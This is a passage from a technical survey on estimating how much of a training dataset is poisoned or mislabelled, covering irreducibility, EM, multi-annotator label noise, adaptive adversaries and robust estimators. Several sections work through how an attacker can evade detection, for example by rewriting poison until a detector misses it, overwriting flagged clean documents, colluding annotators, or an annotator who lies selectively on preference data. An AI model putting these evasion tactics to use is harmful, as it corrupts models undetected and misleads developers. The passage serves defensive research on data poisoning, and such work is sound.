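| N(0,1), the same as clean samples | 1 | 0% |

The fourth row is the easiest for an attacker to arrange. Let R stand for N(3,1), and suppose half the poison comes from P itself, so that Q = 0.5P + 0.5R. The observed data are then

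0.9P + 0.1(0.5P + 0.5R) = 0.95P + 0.05R.

A dataset with 5% poison, all of it from R, has exactly the same distribution. More data will only make the estimate of 5% more precise.

Random errors can also be reducible. In the earlier example of images relabelled at random from ten classes, κ(Q|P) is 0.1 if each image has one correct label. Although 20% of the images were relabelled, the minimum share is therefore 18%, the share with wrong labels.

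How much the hidden part matters depends on what P and Q describe. If they describe complete training examples, the hidden half of the poison is statistically identical to clean data. The model would learn the same things from it as from clean data, so the missing 5% would matter to someone auditing a supplier but would not affect the model's behaviour. If P and Q describe only suspicion scores, the hidden documents need only match clean ones in score and can be as harmful as the attacker likes. Reducing documents to scores cannot raise the minimum share, because any split of the documents into clean and corrupted parts also splits their scores in the same proportions.

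The lower bound also depends on the reference sample coming from P. Because κ is the lowest ratio, a small mismatch can make the bound badly wrong. If 0.1% of the reference documents are in Welsh and the training set has no Welsh, the ratio for Welsh is zero and the computed minimum share is 100%. Poison in the reference sample lowers the bound instead. If 5% of the reference comes from R, a training set with 10% from R appears to have only 5.3%.

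A developer also cannot check irreducibility by looking at the data. *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* (2026) treats it as an assumption about the hidden components, because the observed distributions determine only the maximal clean proportion, and therefore the minimum poisoned share. To find the true share, the developer needs information about the corruption from another source.

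### Knowledge that can replace irreducibility

Zhu and colleagues start from the probability that a sample is clean, given what it looks like. The highest value of this probability over all possible samples is (1 − ε)/κ(F|P), so irreducibility holds exactly when the probability reaches 1 or comes arbitrarily close to it. When half the poison comes from P, the highest value is 0.9/0.95, or 94.7%, so even the sample most likely to be clean has a 5.3% chance of being poisoned.

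Knowing this ceiling for one kind of sample is enough to recover the share. Let A be any set of possible samples that occur in clean data, and let s be the highest probability of being clean within A. Zhu and colleagues prove that

1 − ε = s · inf f(x)/p(x), with the infimum taken over A only.

Suppose a specialist can recognise every poisoned sample that scores below zero, and finds that 94.7% of the samples scoring below zero are clean. The lowest density ratio in that region is 0.95. Multiplying the two gives an estimated clean share of 0.947 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90, so the estimated poisoned share is 10%, which matches the true share.

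Their algorithm applies this as a correction to existing estimators. It discards some samples at random, keeping each with a probability equal to an upper bound on its chance of being clean. It then estimates the clean proportion of the kept samples in the usual way and multiplies the result by the fraction it kept. In this example it would keep 94.7% of the low-scoring samples and all the others, or 97.5% of the dataset. The ordinary estimate for the kept samples is 92.3%, so the corrected estimate is 0.975 × 0.923 = 0.90.

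Even a cautious lower bound improves the estimate. If the specialist can say only that at least 2% of low-scoring samples are poisoned, the estimate rises from 5% to 6.9%. As long as the bound is valid, the corrected estimate never exceeds the true share. A guess that 10% of those samples are poisoned would raise the estimate to 14.5%, which could exceed the true share.

Zhu and colleagues tested the correction in ten settings that violated irreducibility. In one, a simulation of gamma rays, the known component was radiation from caesium-137 and the unknown component was background radiation covering the same energies. With 50,000 counts in each sample, four standard estimators of the caesium share had average errors of 3.4 to 16.3 percentage points. The correction reduced these to between 1.3 and 4.2 points. Across all ten settings, it reduced the average error in 38 of 40 comparisons. For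 the gamma rays, nuclear detection techniques provided a lower bound on the background at certain energies. A developer facing a poisoner would need to know how much of the poison passes for clean data in at least one region, but the poisoner can change where the poison goes.

Specimens of the corruption are another substitute. Sanderson and Scott show that with samples from F, P and Q, the share is identifiable whenever P and Q differ at all:

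ε = [1 − κ(F|P)] / [1 − κ(Q|P)].

In the running example this is 0.05/0.5 = 10%. The specimens have to represent everything the attacker inserts, including the innocent-looking half. If the developer has caught only the conspicuous samples, which come from R, the denominator is 1 and the estimate is 5% again.

A known shape for Q can also determine the share. Gadat, Kahn and colleagues (2016), in *Parameter recovery in two-component contamination mixtures*, assume that the clean density is known and that the corrupting density is the same curve, shifted by an unknown distance μ. They prove that the data then determine both the share and the shift, whatever the shape of the curve. For a clean distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, two moments are enough. The corruption moves the mean to m = εμ and adds v = ε(1 − ε)μ² to the variance, so

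ε = m²/(m² + v).

With 10% of scores from N(3,1), m is 0.3 and v is 0.81, which gives 0.09/0.90 = 10%. The estimate becomes much less precise when the two curves are close together. Gadat and colleagues derive a worst-case bound on the error that is proportional to 1/(μ²√n), apart from a logarithmic factor, where μ is the shift between the curves and n is the number of samples. Halving the shift therefore requires roughly sixteen times as many samples for the same accuracy.

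Knowing the shape of the poison's distribution can reveal the true share when the density ratio fails. If 10% of scores come from N(0,2), the density ratio gives a minimum share of 5%, but a developer who knows that exact distribution can find the true share, ε, from the variance, which is 1 + 3ε. This works only if the poison has the assumed shape. If half the poison comes from P and the other half from N(3,1), m is 0.15 and v is 0.4275, and the formula for shifted curves gives 5% instead of 10%.

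### Label errors

Labels raise a further difficulty because people can disagree about an input without anyone making a mistake. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, give two explanations for an input that gets the positive label 70% of the time. Suppose the input is a certain kind of email and the positive label is "spam". In the first explanation, all such emails are spam and 30% of the labels are flipped. In the second, 70% of them are spam, and annotators mislabel 10% of the spam and 23.3% of the legitimate emails, so 14% of the labels are flipped. It is also possible that 70% are spam and every label is correct. One label per email is not enough to distinguish these cases, even with unlimited emails.

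Several labels for the same email can. Suppose each annotator's reliability η is the same for both classes, and annotators make their mistakes independently. Let a = 2η − 1, and let cᵢⱼ be the rate at which annotators i and j agree minus the rate at which they disagree. Independence implies cᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ. Two annotators provide one such equation with two unknowns. A third annotator makes it three equations with three unknowns, and

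a₁² = c₁₂·c₁₃/c₂₃.

If the annotators are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, the three pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of emails. The values of c are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so a₁² = 0.64, and the positive square root gives η₁ = 90%. The negative root fits equally well, so as with EM, the developer still has to assume that most labels are right.

Liu, Cheng and Zhang prove that three labels per input are necessary and sufficient for any number of classes. They assume that the labels are independent given the input and its true class, have the same error rates, and are "informative" (the matrix of error rates is invertible). Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, drop the invertibility condition and need 2C − 1 labels for C classes, which is three labels for two classes and 19 for ten. WebVision, an image dataset with 1,000 classes, would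 need 1,998 additional labels per image.

Independence is a strong assumption to make about an attacker. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 collude and always give the same label, which is right 60% of the time, while annotator 3 works honestly and is right 90% of the time. Then c₁₂ is 1, and c₁₃ and c₂₃ are both 0.16. The formula gives both colluders a reliability of 100% and the honest annotator one of 58%. The developer would estimate that the colluders had flipped none of their labels, when they had flipped 40%.

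Since most datasets have one label per input, Nguyen and colleagues generate the extra labels from similar inputs and then run EM on them. This works if similar inputs have the same true class and their labelling errors are independent. Liu, Cheng and Zhang cite measurements of how often an input and its two nearest neighbours have the same true label. The rate was more than 99% when similarity was measured with a model trained on clean labels, but only about 80% with a model trained on noisy labels. An attacker can break the independence condition by flipping the labels of all lottery emails. Similar emails then have the same wrong label, so it appears to be correct.

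If label flips don't depend on the input's content, single labels can be enough. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2016) treats each noisy class as a reference sample for the other. Suppose 10% of the emails labelled "legitimate" are spam and 20% of those labelled "spam" are legitimate. The "legitimate" pile is then a mixture of truly legitimate emails and the whole "spam" pile, with the "spam" pile given a weight of 0.1/(1 − 0.2) = 12.5%. The same calculation in the other direction gives 0.2/(1 − 0.1) = 22.2%. Both weights are maximal proportions of the kind κ measures, and the two true error rates can be calculated from them. The method requires that the two error rates add up to less than 1 and that each true class is irreducible with respect to the other. Among the explanations that fit the data, it selects the one with the most label noise.

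The estimate can therefore be too high rather than too low. In preference data with a uniform flip rate of 10%, a pair on which everyone sincerely agrees will show 90% agreement, and the developer can infer the rate from the most one-sided pairs. But if sincere agreement never exceeds 95%, reported agreement will peak at 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%, and the developer will infer a flip rate of 14% because some honest disagreement is counted as error.

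### Estimators that report only a lower bound

Without any such knowledge of the corruption, a developer with a clean reference sample can still establish that the share is at least a certain size. Blanchard, Lee and Scott show that any test that flags samples will do, however bad it is at detecting corruption. Let S be the set of flagged samples. Even if the test flags every corrupted sample, F(S) can be at most (1 − ε)P(S) + ε, and solving for ε gives

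ε ≥ [F(S) − P(S)] / [1 − P(S)].

In the earlier case where 10% of scores come from N(3,1), a test that flags scores above 2 flags 84% of the corrupted samples and only 2.3% of the clean ones, giving a lower bound of 8.4% on the corrupted share. A test that flags scores above 0 would be a very poor filter because it also flags half the clean samples, but its lower bound is 9.97% because it misses almost no corrupted samples.

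With limited data, the developer has to subtract a margin from the observed F(S) and add one to the observed P(S). For a test fixed in advance and 95% confidence overall, a standard inequality gives a margin of 1.4 percentage points with 10,000 samples in each set. If the observed rates match their expected values, flagging scores above 0 now guarantees only that the poisoned share is at least 4.7%, because dividing by 1 − P(S) magnifies the margins. Flagging scores above 1 guarantees at least 6.6%. With a million samples in each set, flagging scores above 0 guarantees at least 9.5%. Blanchard, Lee and Scott extend this approach to searches over many tests, which need wider margins, and prove that the bound converges to the minimum share as both samples grow.

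Known poisoned samples can raise the lower bound above that minimum. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) derives such a bound for test questions that leak into training data, and the same algebra applies to poisoning. The numerator is the average score of the audited items minus that of clean items. The denominator is the average score of items the model is known to have seen, minus that of clean items. Error margins reduce the numerator and enlarge the denominator. In the case where half the poison comes from P, suppose each sample scores 1 if it is above the threshold of 1 and 0 if it is below. With a million samples of each kind, the formula gives a lower bound of 9.2%, while no bound from the clean reference alone could reliably exceed 5%.

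For data that fall into categories, *Contamination Estimation via Convex Relaxations*, by Malloy, Alfeld and Barford, looks for the smallest number of samples that a developer would have to discard before the rest passed a test of fit to the clean distribution. In the example with news, code and forum posts, removing 1,000 forum posts from a training set of 10,000 documents makes the rest match the clean proportions exactly. The test tolerates small deviations, so the reported number is somewhat lower than 1,000, but the share it implies approaches the minimum share as the dataset grows. Malloy and colleagues assume nothing about where the discarded samples came from, but they acknowledge that corruption that exactly follows the clean distribution should go unreported.

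There is no matching upper bound. Blanchard, Lee and Scott prove that, for continuous data, no method can guarantee an upper limit below 100% without further assumptions, even if Q is irreducible. Suppose 10% of scores are corrupted, with values uniform between −10 and 10. This Q is irreducible because only clean scores can fall beyond ±10, but fewer than one in 10²² of them do. In the range where data actually occur, q/p is lowest at a score of 0, where it is 0.125, so the estimate from any realistic dataset will be about 8.7% instead of 10%. An attacker can make this discrepancy as large as they like by choosing a Q that copies P everywhere except in a very rare region.

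A developer can therefore conclude from the data that at least 5% of the samples are corrupted, but not that at most 5% are. This is a problem for defences that need an upper limit to guarantee a detection rate. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues designed an anomaly detection method with such a guarantee. For cases where no upper limit is available, they tried using nine estimators of the share instead.

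## Theory: random corruption and corruption chosen by an adversary

An estimate that goes beyond a lower bound depends on assumptions about how the corruption arose. EM keeps the assumption in Huber's model that the indicators are independent of one another, and adds the assumption that Q has the shape the developer gave it. When it fits a reliability for each source, it also assumes that a source's errors don't depend on the content of what it labels. Careless annotators come close to satisfying these assumptions, but an attacker doesn't have to. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, note that most methods for estimating workers' reliability together with the true answers assume that every worker is benign and every error is random.

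### Poison in an unexpected place

Suppose a detector flags 5% of clean documents, and the developer expects it to flag 80% of poisoned ones. With only two outcomes, flagged or not, EM settles on the share that reproduces the observed rate of flags. If the true share is ε and the detector actually flags a fraction s of the poison, then

estimated share = ε · (s − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05),

or zero if s is below 5%. With a true share of 10%, the estimate is correct when s is 80%. If the attacker rewrites the poison until the detector flags only 20% of it, the estimate drops to 2%, and at 5% it drops to zero. The number of documents does not appear in the formula, so collecting more of them doesn't help.

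The estimate can also rise. If the detector flags all of the poison, the estimate is 12.7%, but a developer who had expected it to flag only 20% would get 63%. Some attackers would welcome this, because a high estimate may lead the developer to discard a competitor's data or to overcorrect for flipped preferences.

Using EM to re-estimate the rate at which poisoned samples are flagged does not solve this problem, because different shares of poison can produce the same overall flag rate. For example, if 5% of clean samples are flagged, the overall flag rate is 6.5% both when 10% of the dataset is poisoned and a fifth of the poison is flagged, and when 2% is poisoned and four fifths of the poison is flagged.

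### Linked samples

Attackers rarely choose independently at random whether to corrupt each document. For example, a supplier might corrupt a whole batch or none of it. With P and Q fixed, this dependence hardly affects the estimate, because the log-likelihood is a sum over samples and depends only on which scores occur and how often.

Suppose 10,000 documents arrive in ten batches of 1,000, and each batch has a 10% chance of being entirely poisoned. The dataset then has no poison about a third of the time and at least 20% poison about a quarter of the time. EM estimates the share in the dataset the developer has. If that estimate is used for the underlying probability, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points even with a perfect detector, but the correct figure is 9.5.

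An attacker who can edit the dataset can lower the estimate further by choosing which clean documents to overwrite. Suppose the detector flags about 500 of 10,000 clean documents, and the attacker replaces 1,000 of the 10,000 with poison, half of which the detector flags. If the attacker picks the documents at random, about 450 flagged clean ones remain, the total number of flags is 950, and EM estimates a share of 6%. If the attacker overwrites all 500 flagged clean documents and 500 others, the total stays at 500 and the estimate is zero. With random overwriting, an estimate of zero would require poison that the detector flags only 5% of the time.

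An attacker doesn't need to see the particular sample to use that trick, though, because "overwrite whatever the detector flags" is a rule that can be chosen in advance. Seeing the sample also lets the attacker cancel chance fluctuations, but these are small. With 10,000 documents, the fraction of clean ones flagged has a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points, and a fluctuation of that size shifts the estimated share by about 0.3 points. By contrast, poison that resembles clean data can take the estimate from 10% to zero at any sample size.

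For a fixed scoring rule, placement does much more damage than dependence. This is less certain for a neural network that learns P from the same data, because its many parameters give an informed attacker many chance patterns to exploit at once. It does not hold for methods that infer reliability from agreement between annotators. In the earlier example, the two colluding annotators hid a flip rate of 40% by always giving the same label.

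### An annotator who lies selectively

*Robust Assignment of Labels for Active Learning with Sparse and Noisy Annotations* (2023) states the assumptions behind EM for several annotators. An annotator's label depends only on the annotator and the item's true class, and annotators' errors are independent given that class. More recent systems largely keep these assumptions. *Label Curation Using Agentic AI* (2026) gives each annotator a table of error rates, which can represent an annotator who tends to confuse one class with another but not one who lies about a particular company. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) fits such a table for each annotator of preference data, then averages its diagonal into a single reliability score.

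When each annotator has a single reliability score, an annotator can raise it by labeling ordinary items correctly, which makes their false labels on a few chosen items more credible. In the preference model of Cao and colleagues, the posterior probability that a label is correct depends on the annotator's fitted reliability η and on a, the probability the language model assigns to the reported order. The table compares two annotators who report the same preference.

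| Model's probability for the reported order | Posterior with reliability 0.98 | Posterior with reliability 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

At a model probability of 0.1, the posterior is (0.1 × 0.98)/(0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 0.84 for the more reliable annotator and (0.1 × 0.70)/(0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.30) ≈ 0.21 for the less reliable one. A label counts as probably correct whenever the model probability a is greater than 1 − η. For the annotator with a record of 0.98, this holds unless the model gives the reported order a probability below 2%. Cao and colleagues point out that the posterior is close to the annotator's reliability early in training, when the model has few firm preferences, so a deliberately false label from this annotator enters training at almost full weight.

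To see what happens to the estimated share, suppose this annotator labels 1,000 pairs and lies on 18 of them, all about one product, and that the model correctly gives one of the two orders a probability of 0.9 on every pair. About 98 of the 982 honest labels report the less likely order, because sincere preferences sometimes go that way. All 18 lies also report the less likely order, bringing the total to about 116. EM picks the reliability η at which 0.1·η + 0.9·(1 − η) equals 0.116, which is η = 0.98.

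This implies about 20 wrong labels, close to the 18 lies the annotator told, but EM assigns most of the errors to the wrong labels. It gives each of the 116 unlikely labels the same 16% probability of being wrong, so the 18 lies account for only about three of the 20 estimated errors. Most of the rest fall on labels where the annotator honestly reported an unusual preference.

The estimated total share of flipped labels also becomes wrong. If nobody else labelled pairs about this product and the model is free to fit them, the next M-step raises its probability for the false order from 0.1 to 0.84. The E-step after that gives the false labels a posterior probability of more than 0.99 of being correct. Once the model has fully learned them, and if its other preferences stay as they were, the likelihood is highest at a reliability of exactly 1, so the estimated share of flipped labels falls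 from 2% to zero.

Low reliability only delays this. With η held at 0.70, the posterior for a lie rises from 0.21 to 0.38 and then to 0.59 over three rounds, and it keeps rising. Honest labels on the same or similar pairs stop the process. If annotators err independently and the model's own prediction is 50/50, it takes two honest annotators with reliabilities of 0.90 to outweigh one liar at 0.98, since their combined odds are 81 to 1 against the liar's 49 to 1. The attacker can work this out too, and would do best to lie on pairs that few others have labelled and agree with the other annotators on pairs where the outcome is already settled.

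The same weakness affects numerical ratings. The Gaussian truth model, an EM method that Fang and colleagues attacked, fits a variance for each worker and weights that worker's ratings by the inverse of that variance. If nine honest workers each have a fitted variance of 100 and an attacker has obtained one of 4, the attacker holds 74% of the weight (ignoring the model's prior). When the honest ratings average 0 and the attacker submits 80, the combined rating is 59.

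Fang and colleagues computed the malicious workers' ratings by optimisation, taking into account how a truth-discovery method would respond. One of their datasets has 700 documents, each rated for sentiment from −100 to 100 by ten of its 38 workers. When 10% of workers were malicious, the attack raised the average estimation error to 93.69 under another widely used weighting method. This attacker knew the aggregation method. Fang and colleagues also considered an attacker who saw only some of the honest ratings.

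A developer could drop the assumption about sources by fitting a separate reliability to every comparison, as Luo and colleagues do. A source's accurate labels then no longer make its deliberately false ones look reliable. But the model now has one reliability for each label, and without a penalty the likelihood is highest when every label that contradicts the model has a reliability of 0. In the example, that would raise the estimated share of wrong labels from 1.8%, which was too low, to 11.6%. Luo and colleagues therefore penalise the weights and assume that most comparisons are reliable, but the estimate then depends heavily on the strength of the penalty.

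### What an attacker gains by seeing the data

The detector example suggested that seeing the clean sample gives an attacker little advantage. Theorists have studied whether this holds for learning and testing in general. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) proved that adaptive and oblivious adversaries are equivalent when they can only add samples. It also proved an equivalence for statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through estimated averages.

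Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, extended the equivalence to all algorithms and all the usual kinds of corruption. They first published the theorem in 2024. Their basic oblivious adversary differs slightly from the one defined earlier, in that it replaces P with another distribution within a fixed budget, and the samples are then drawn independently from that distribution. It can therefore also make chosen kinds of clean data rarer.

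The construction is simple. Take any algorithm that uses n samples and works against the oblivious adversary. Collect a larger dataset of m samples, let the adaptive adversary corrupt it, and run the algorithm on n samples picked from it at random. It then succeeds about as often as before, provided that

m = O(n⁴ · (ln d)² / τ⁴).

Here τ is the tolerated difference in the probability of success, and d is the largest number of values the adversary can choose from for one sample. (The paper writes τ as ε, but this ε is not the corrupted share.) Subsampling works because the adversary has to choose its corruptions before the subsample is drawn. It can exploit coincidences in the large dataset, but it can't know which of them will be in the subsample.

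The bound is far too large to use in practice. For n = 1,000, τ = 0.1 and an adversary who can only flip a binary label (d = 2), it requires about 5 × 10¹⁵ samples, ignoring an unstated constant. If the adversary can rewrite documents of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, it requires about 10²⁴. The bound covers the worst case, and many tasks may need far fewer samples.

Some extra data is unavoidable, however. Blanc and Valiant consider estimating how many different values a uniform distribution can take. With a million possible values, a sample of 2,000 contains about two repeated pairs, and the number of values can be estimated from the frequency of repeats. An adaptive adversary can delete the few repeats, whereas an oblivious one doesn't know where they will be. For k possible values, the task needs roughly √k samples against oblivious deletion and roughly k against adaptive deletion.

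Canonne and colleagues had already found a gap for Gaussian mean testing. The task is to decide whether samples in D dimensions come from a normal distribution centred at zero or from one whose centre is at least a distance α away. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples required is

- against an oblivious adversary: max{√D/α², Dε³/α⁴, min(D^(2/3)·ε^(2/3)/α^(8/3), Dε/α²)}
- against an adaptive adversary: max{√D/α², Dε²/α⁴}.

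For a million dimensions, α = 0.1 and ε = 1%, these come to about 215,000 and 1,000,000, ignoring constants. The gap is partly explained by how the basic test works, which is by measuring the length of the average sample. Even with clean data, the average points in some random direction. An adaptive adversary sees that direction and can line up the poison with it, while an oblivious one has to guess a direction in a million dimensions. Canonne and colleagues note that a single corrupted sample can fool the basic test, even after obvious outliers are removed.

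This is an exception to the rule that placement matters most. It applies when the evidence is a faint pattern spread over the whole dataset, as could well be true of a small dose of poison. But the gap between oblivious and adaptive adversaries seems to exist only for tests with unlimited computation. Canonne and colleagues give a fast test that matches the adaptive figure, and strong evidence that no fast test can do better, even against an oblivious adversary. There is no gap when estimating the mean rather than testing it.

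When the two candidate distributions are fully known, an adversary again gains very little from being adaptive. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) shows that the number of samples needed against an adaptive adversary with share ε lies, up to constant factors, between the numbers needed against oblivious adversaries with shares (1 − δ)ε and (1 + δ)ε, for any fixed δ above zero. The best robust test gives each sample a score, clips extreme scores, and adds up the results. Replacing one sample can change the total by at most the distance between the two clipping limits, and an oblivious adversary can already achieve that full change by moving samples from one extreme to the other. An adaptive adversary has no unknown direction to exploit. The required number of samples can jump when ε changes slightly, so a small δ does not guarantee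 similar sample sizes.

These results are compatible. Under the equivalence theorem, an algorithm may need more samples against an adaptive adversary than against an oblivious one, by up to a polynomial factor, and the gap in mean testing is within that limit. Blanc and Valiant later reported a learning task that is possible with finitely many samples against an oblivious adversary who adds data but impossible against an adaptive one. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the task uses an infinite set of possible samples, which makes ln d infinite and leaves the theorem with no finite bound.

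An adversary can also do more damage by choosing which clean samples to destroy. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compare an adversary who may corrupt a random subset of the examples with one who sees them all and picks the subset. If an efficient learner has to cope with every possible distribution of inputs, the two adversaries are essentially equivalent. If the distribution is fixed, the corruption rates that an efficient learner can tolerate from each can differ by an arbitrarily large factor. For example, under a standard cryptographic assumption, there are tasks that efficient algorithms can learn with a given rate of random-subset corruption but not with a hundredth of that rate when the adversary picks the subset. This is consistent with Blanc and Valiant's theorem, which compares adversaries who differ in what they know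 but have the same freedom to delete samples.

If clean labels never conflict and the same input appears with two different labels, at least one of the two examples must be corrupt. Blanc and colleagues describe a learner that uses these contradictions. An attacker who can choose which examples to overwrite can remove this evidence by overwriting the clean example in each contradictory pair. For learners that ignore contradictions, the gap shrinks to a factor of two in the corruption rate.

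None of these theorems gives a way to estimate ε. They start from a task that is possible against an oblivious adversary and describe how much harder it becomes against an adaptive one. Without restrictions on Q, recovering the share is impossible even in Huber's model, where the adversary is oblivious, so the theorems have no guarantee to extend. Blanc and Valiant's result covers every algorithm, so it does apply to a program that outputs an estimated share. It implies that, after enough subsampling, an adaptive attacker can force the estimate below a threshold such as 1% only slightly more often than an oblivious attacker with the same budget. But subsampling leaves the share of poison unchanged on average and doesn't make the poison easier to distinguish from clean data.

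### Unequal rates and restricted attackers

Some models lie between random errors and an unrestricted adversary. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, give each sample its own probability λᵢ of being corrupted. Samples are still selected for corruption independently, but the corrupted values can depend on one another and on the clean data. This model suits a dataset assembled from several suppliers of different quality.

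For estimating the mean of data that lie within a distance r of the origin, they prove that the smallest achievable squared error is, up to a constant factor,

r² · min over t of [1/N(t) + t²],

where N(t) is the number of samples whose corruption rate is at most t. The term 1/N(t) is the cost of having few samples, and t² is the cost of accepting dirty ones. A developer can achieve this error by choosing the best t and discarding everything above it.

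Suppose a developer has 1,000 samples with a corruption rate of 1% and another 100,000 with a rate of 20%. Using only the cleaner samples gives 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011, and using everything gives about 0.04, so the developer should discard the larger group, which is 99% of the data. If the larger group had a rate of 2%, using everything would give about 0.0004, and the developer should keep it all.

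Chaudhuri and colleagues assume that the rates are known, although upper bounds correct to within a constant factor are enough. They suggest that past performance can often provide such bounds. This is reasonable for honest but uneven suppliers. But a supplier who sends clean data until it attacks will have a low estimated rate and pass the threshold, just as the selective liar kept a reliability of 0.98.

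Mean-shift contamination limits the attacker's control over individual samples. Clean samples come from a normal distribution with an unknown mean μ, and each corrupted sample comes from a normal distribution with the same spread but a mean the attacker chooses. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination*, contrast this with Huber's model, where the error in an estimate of μ stays at least proportional to the corrupted share however much data there is. Under mean shift, the error can be made as small as desired with enough data, as long as fewer than half the samples are corrupted.

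Every sample, clean or corrupted, has passed through the same known noise, so with unlimited data the developer can undo the noise mathematically and recover the distribution of the underlying means. The clean samples all have the mean μ, so they appear as a single spike that holds more than half of the total. For a fixed corrupted share, the number of samples needed to reach an error of a grows exponentially in 1/a², so halving the error raises the number of samples to its fourth power. Diakonikolas and colleagues found the first efficient algorithm for many dimensions, and it doesn't need to know the corrupted share.

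Their result concerns μ, but the same reasoning also bears on ε. The height of the spike is the clean share plus the share of any poison whose mean is exactly μ. If the attacker puts no means at μ, unlimited data would reveal the clean share. But the attacker can put them so close to μ that they are hard to distinguish from it with limited data. Suppose 10% of scores have a mean of 0.1 and the rest have a mean of 0. If the clean mean is unknown, the clearest trace of the poison is a variance of 1.0009 instead of 1, and it takes about 2.5 million samples for that excess to equal its own standard error.

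The model is plausible when an attacker can bias a measurement but not control its random error, as with a tampered sensor. An attacker who writes poisoned documents and can run the developer's scoring model on them can also control the random error, by keeping the versions whose scores look clean.

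## Theory: what it costs not to know the share

If an attacker can push the estimated share towards zero, a developer may prefer methods that don't use that estimate. Some of these methods estimate properties of the clean data, such as the mean, almost as accurately as methods that are given the true share. But the developer has no good way to tell how accurate the result is.

### Robust estimates that do not need the share

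The median is the simplest example. In the running example, 90% of scores come from N(0,1) and 10% from N(3,1). The mean of all the scores is 0.30 and the median is 0.14. If the attacker moves the poison to scores around 1,000, the mean rises to 100 but the median stays at 0.14, because it depends only on how many scores lie on each side of it.

Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, give an explicit error bound for clean scores from N(θ,1). If n is large and ε is small, then with probability at least 95% the median lies within

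2.57·(1.36/√n + ε)

of θ, whatever the corrupting distribution Q. Computing the median doesn't require ε, and even a method that knows ε can improve on this error only by a constant factor.

Many other robust estimators, including the filter algorithm described earlier, take an assumed share β as input. They guarantee an error of at most f(β) if the true share is no higher than β, and guarantee nothing if it is higher. Since f rises with β, a cautious setting makes the guarantee weaker. Lepski's method, which dates from the early 1990s, chooses the setting from the data:

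1. Run the estimator at every β in a grid of possible shares.
2. Compare the answer at each β with the answer at every larger value β′. They agree if they differ by at most f(β) + f(β′).
3. Keep the answer from the smallest β that agrees with all the larger ones.

The table shows an example with f(β) = 2β.

| Assumed share β | Guaranteed error f(β) | Answer | Agrees with all larger values |
|---|---|---|---|
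| 20% | 0.40 | 0.10 | yes |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.04 | yes |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.05 | yes |
| 2.5% | 0.05 | 0.03 | yes |
| 1.25% | 0.025 | 0.30 | no |

The last two answers differ by 0.27, more than the allowed 0.075, so the method keeps the answer 0.03 from β = 2.5%.

Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022) show in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* that this procedure works for any robust estimator with a known error curve f. Let α be the smallest grid value that is at least the true share. The answers at α and at every larger value are within their guaranteed errors of the truth, so the answer at α agrees with those at all larger values. The method therefore selects α or a smaller value. The selected answer differs from the answer at α by at most 2f(α), and the answer at α differs from the truth by at most f(α), so the total error is at most 3f(α), three times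 the guarantee at α.

A variant draws a ball of radius f(β) around each answer and picks a point where the balls overlap. This reduces the factor from three to two, and Jain and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a smaller factor from the answers alone. The argument also applies to adaptive adversaries, as long as the original estimator can handle them. The extra computation is modest for a simple estimator. A grid from 50% down to 0.1% takes 10 runs if each value is half the one before, or 67 runs if the values are 10% apart.

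The selected β is a poor estimate of the share. If the poison resembles clean data, it disturbs none of the answers, and the method selects the smallest value on the grid however much poison there is. As long as the estimator's guarantees hold, the selected value is at most one grid step above the true share, but it can be far lower.

Lepski's method also requires that overestimating the share is safe. The corrected preference loss of Chowdhury and colleagues doesn't meet this requirement, because assuming too high a flip rate makes the model exaggerate preferences. Jain and colleagues leave regression and gradient descent as open questions, and nobody has a proven error curve for training a large neural network. A developer can still train at several assumed shares and compare the resulting models, but the factor-of-three guarantee doesn't apply.

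### A second unknown can defeat the method

Lepski's method can fail when the developer knows neither the poisoned share ε nor the standard deviation σ of the clean data. Jain and colleagues consider clean data that may have any distribution with standard deviation σ. If the developer knows either σ or ε, simple trimming estimates the mean with an error of order σ√ε. Suppose instead that both are unknown, and 90% of the observations are 0 and 10% are 21. The data may all be clean, with a mean of 2.1, or the 0s may be clean and the 21s poison, with a clean mean of 0. In both cases σ√ε is zero, because ε = 0 in the first and σ = 0 in the second. No method can match trimming's accuracy in both cases, because it would have to return both 2.1 and 0 for the same data.

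Liu and Gao (2018), in *Density Estimation with Contaminated Data*, find a similar limit when estimating the density of clean data at a single point. The usual estimator counts the samples in a window of width h around the point. If the clean density has smoothness s, the squared error is, up to a constant, the largest of

1/(nh), h²ˢ and ε²/h².

The first term is random noise, the second is blurring, and the third is the effect of an attacker who puts all the poison inside the window. A wider window dilutes the poison but blurs the density more. With the best window and unlimited data, a share of 1% causes an error of order 0.1 if s = 1 and 0.05 if s = 2.

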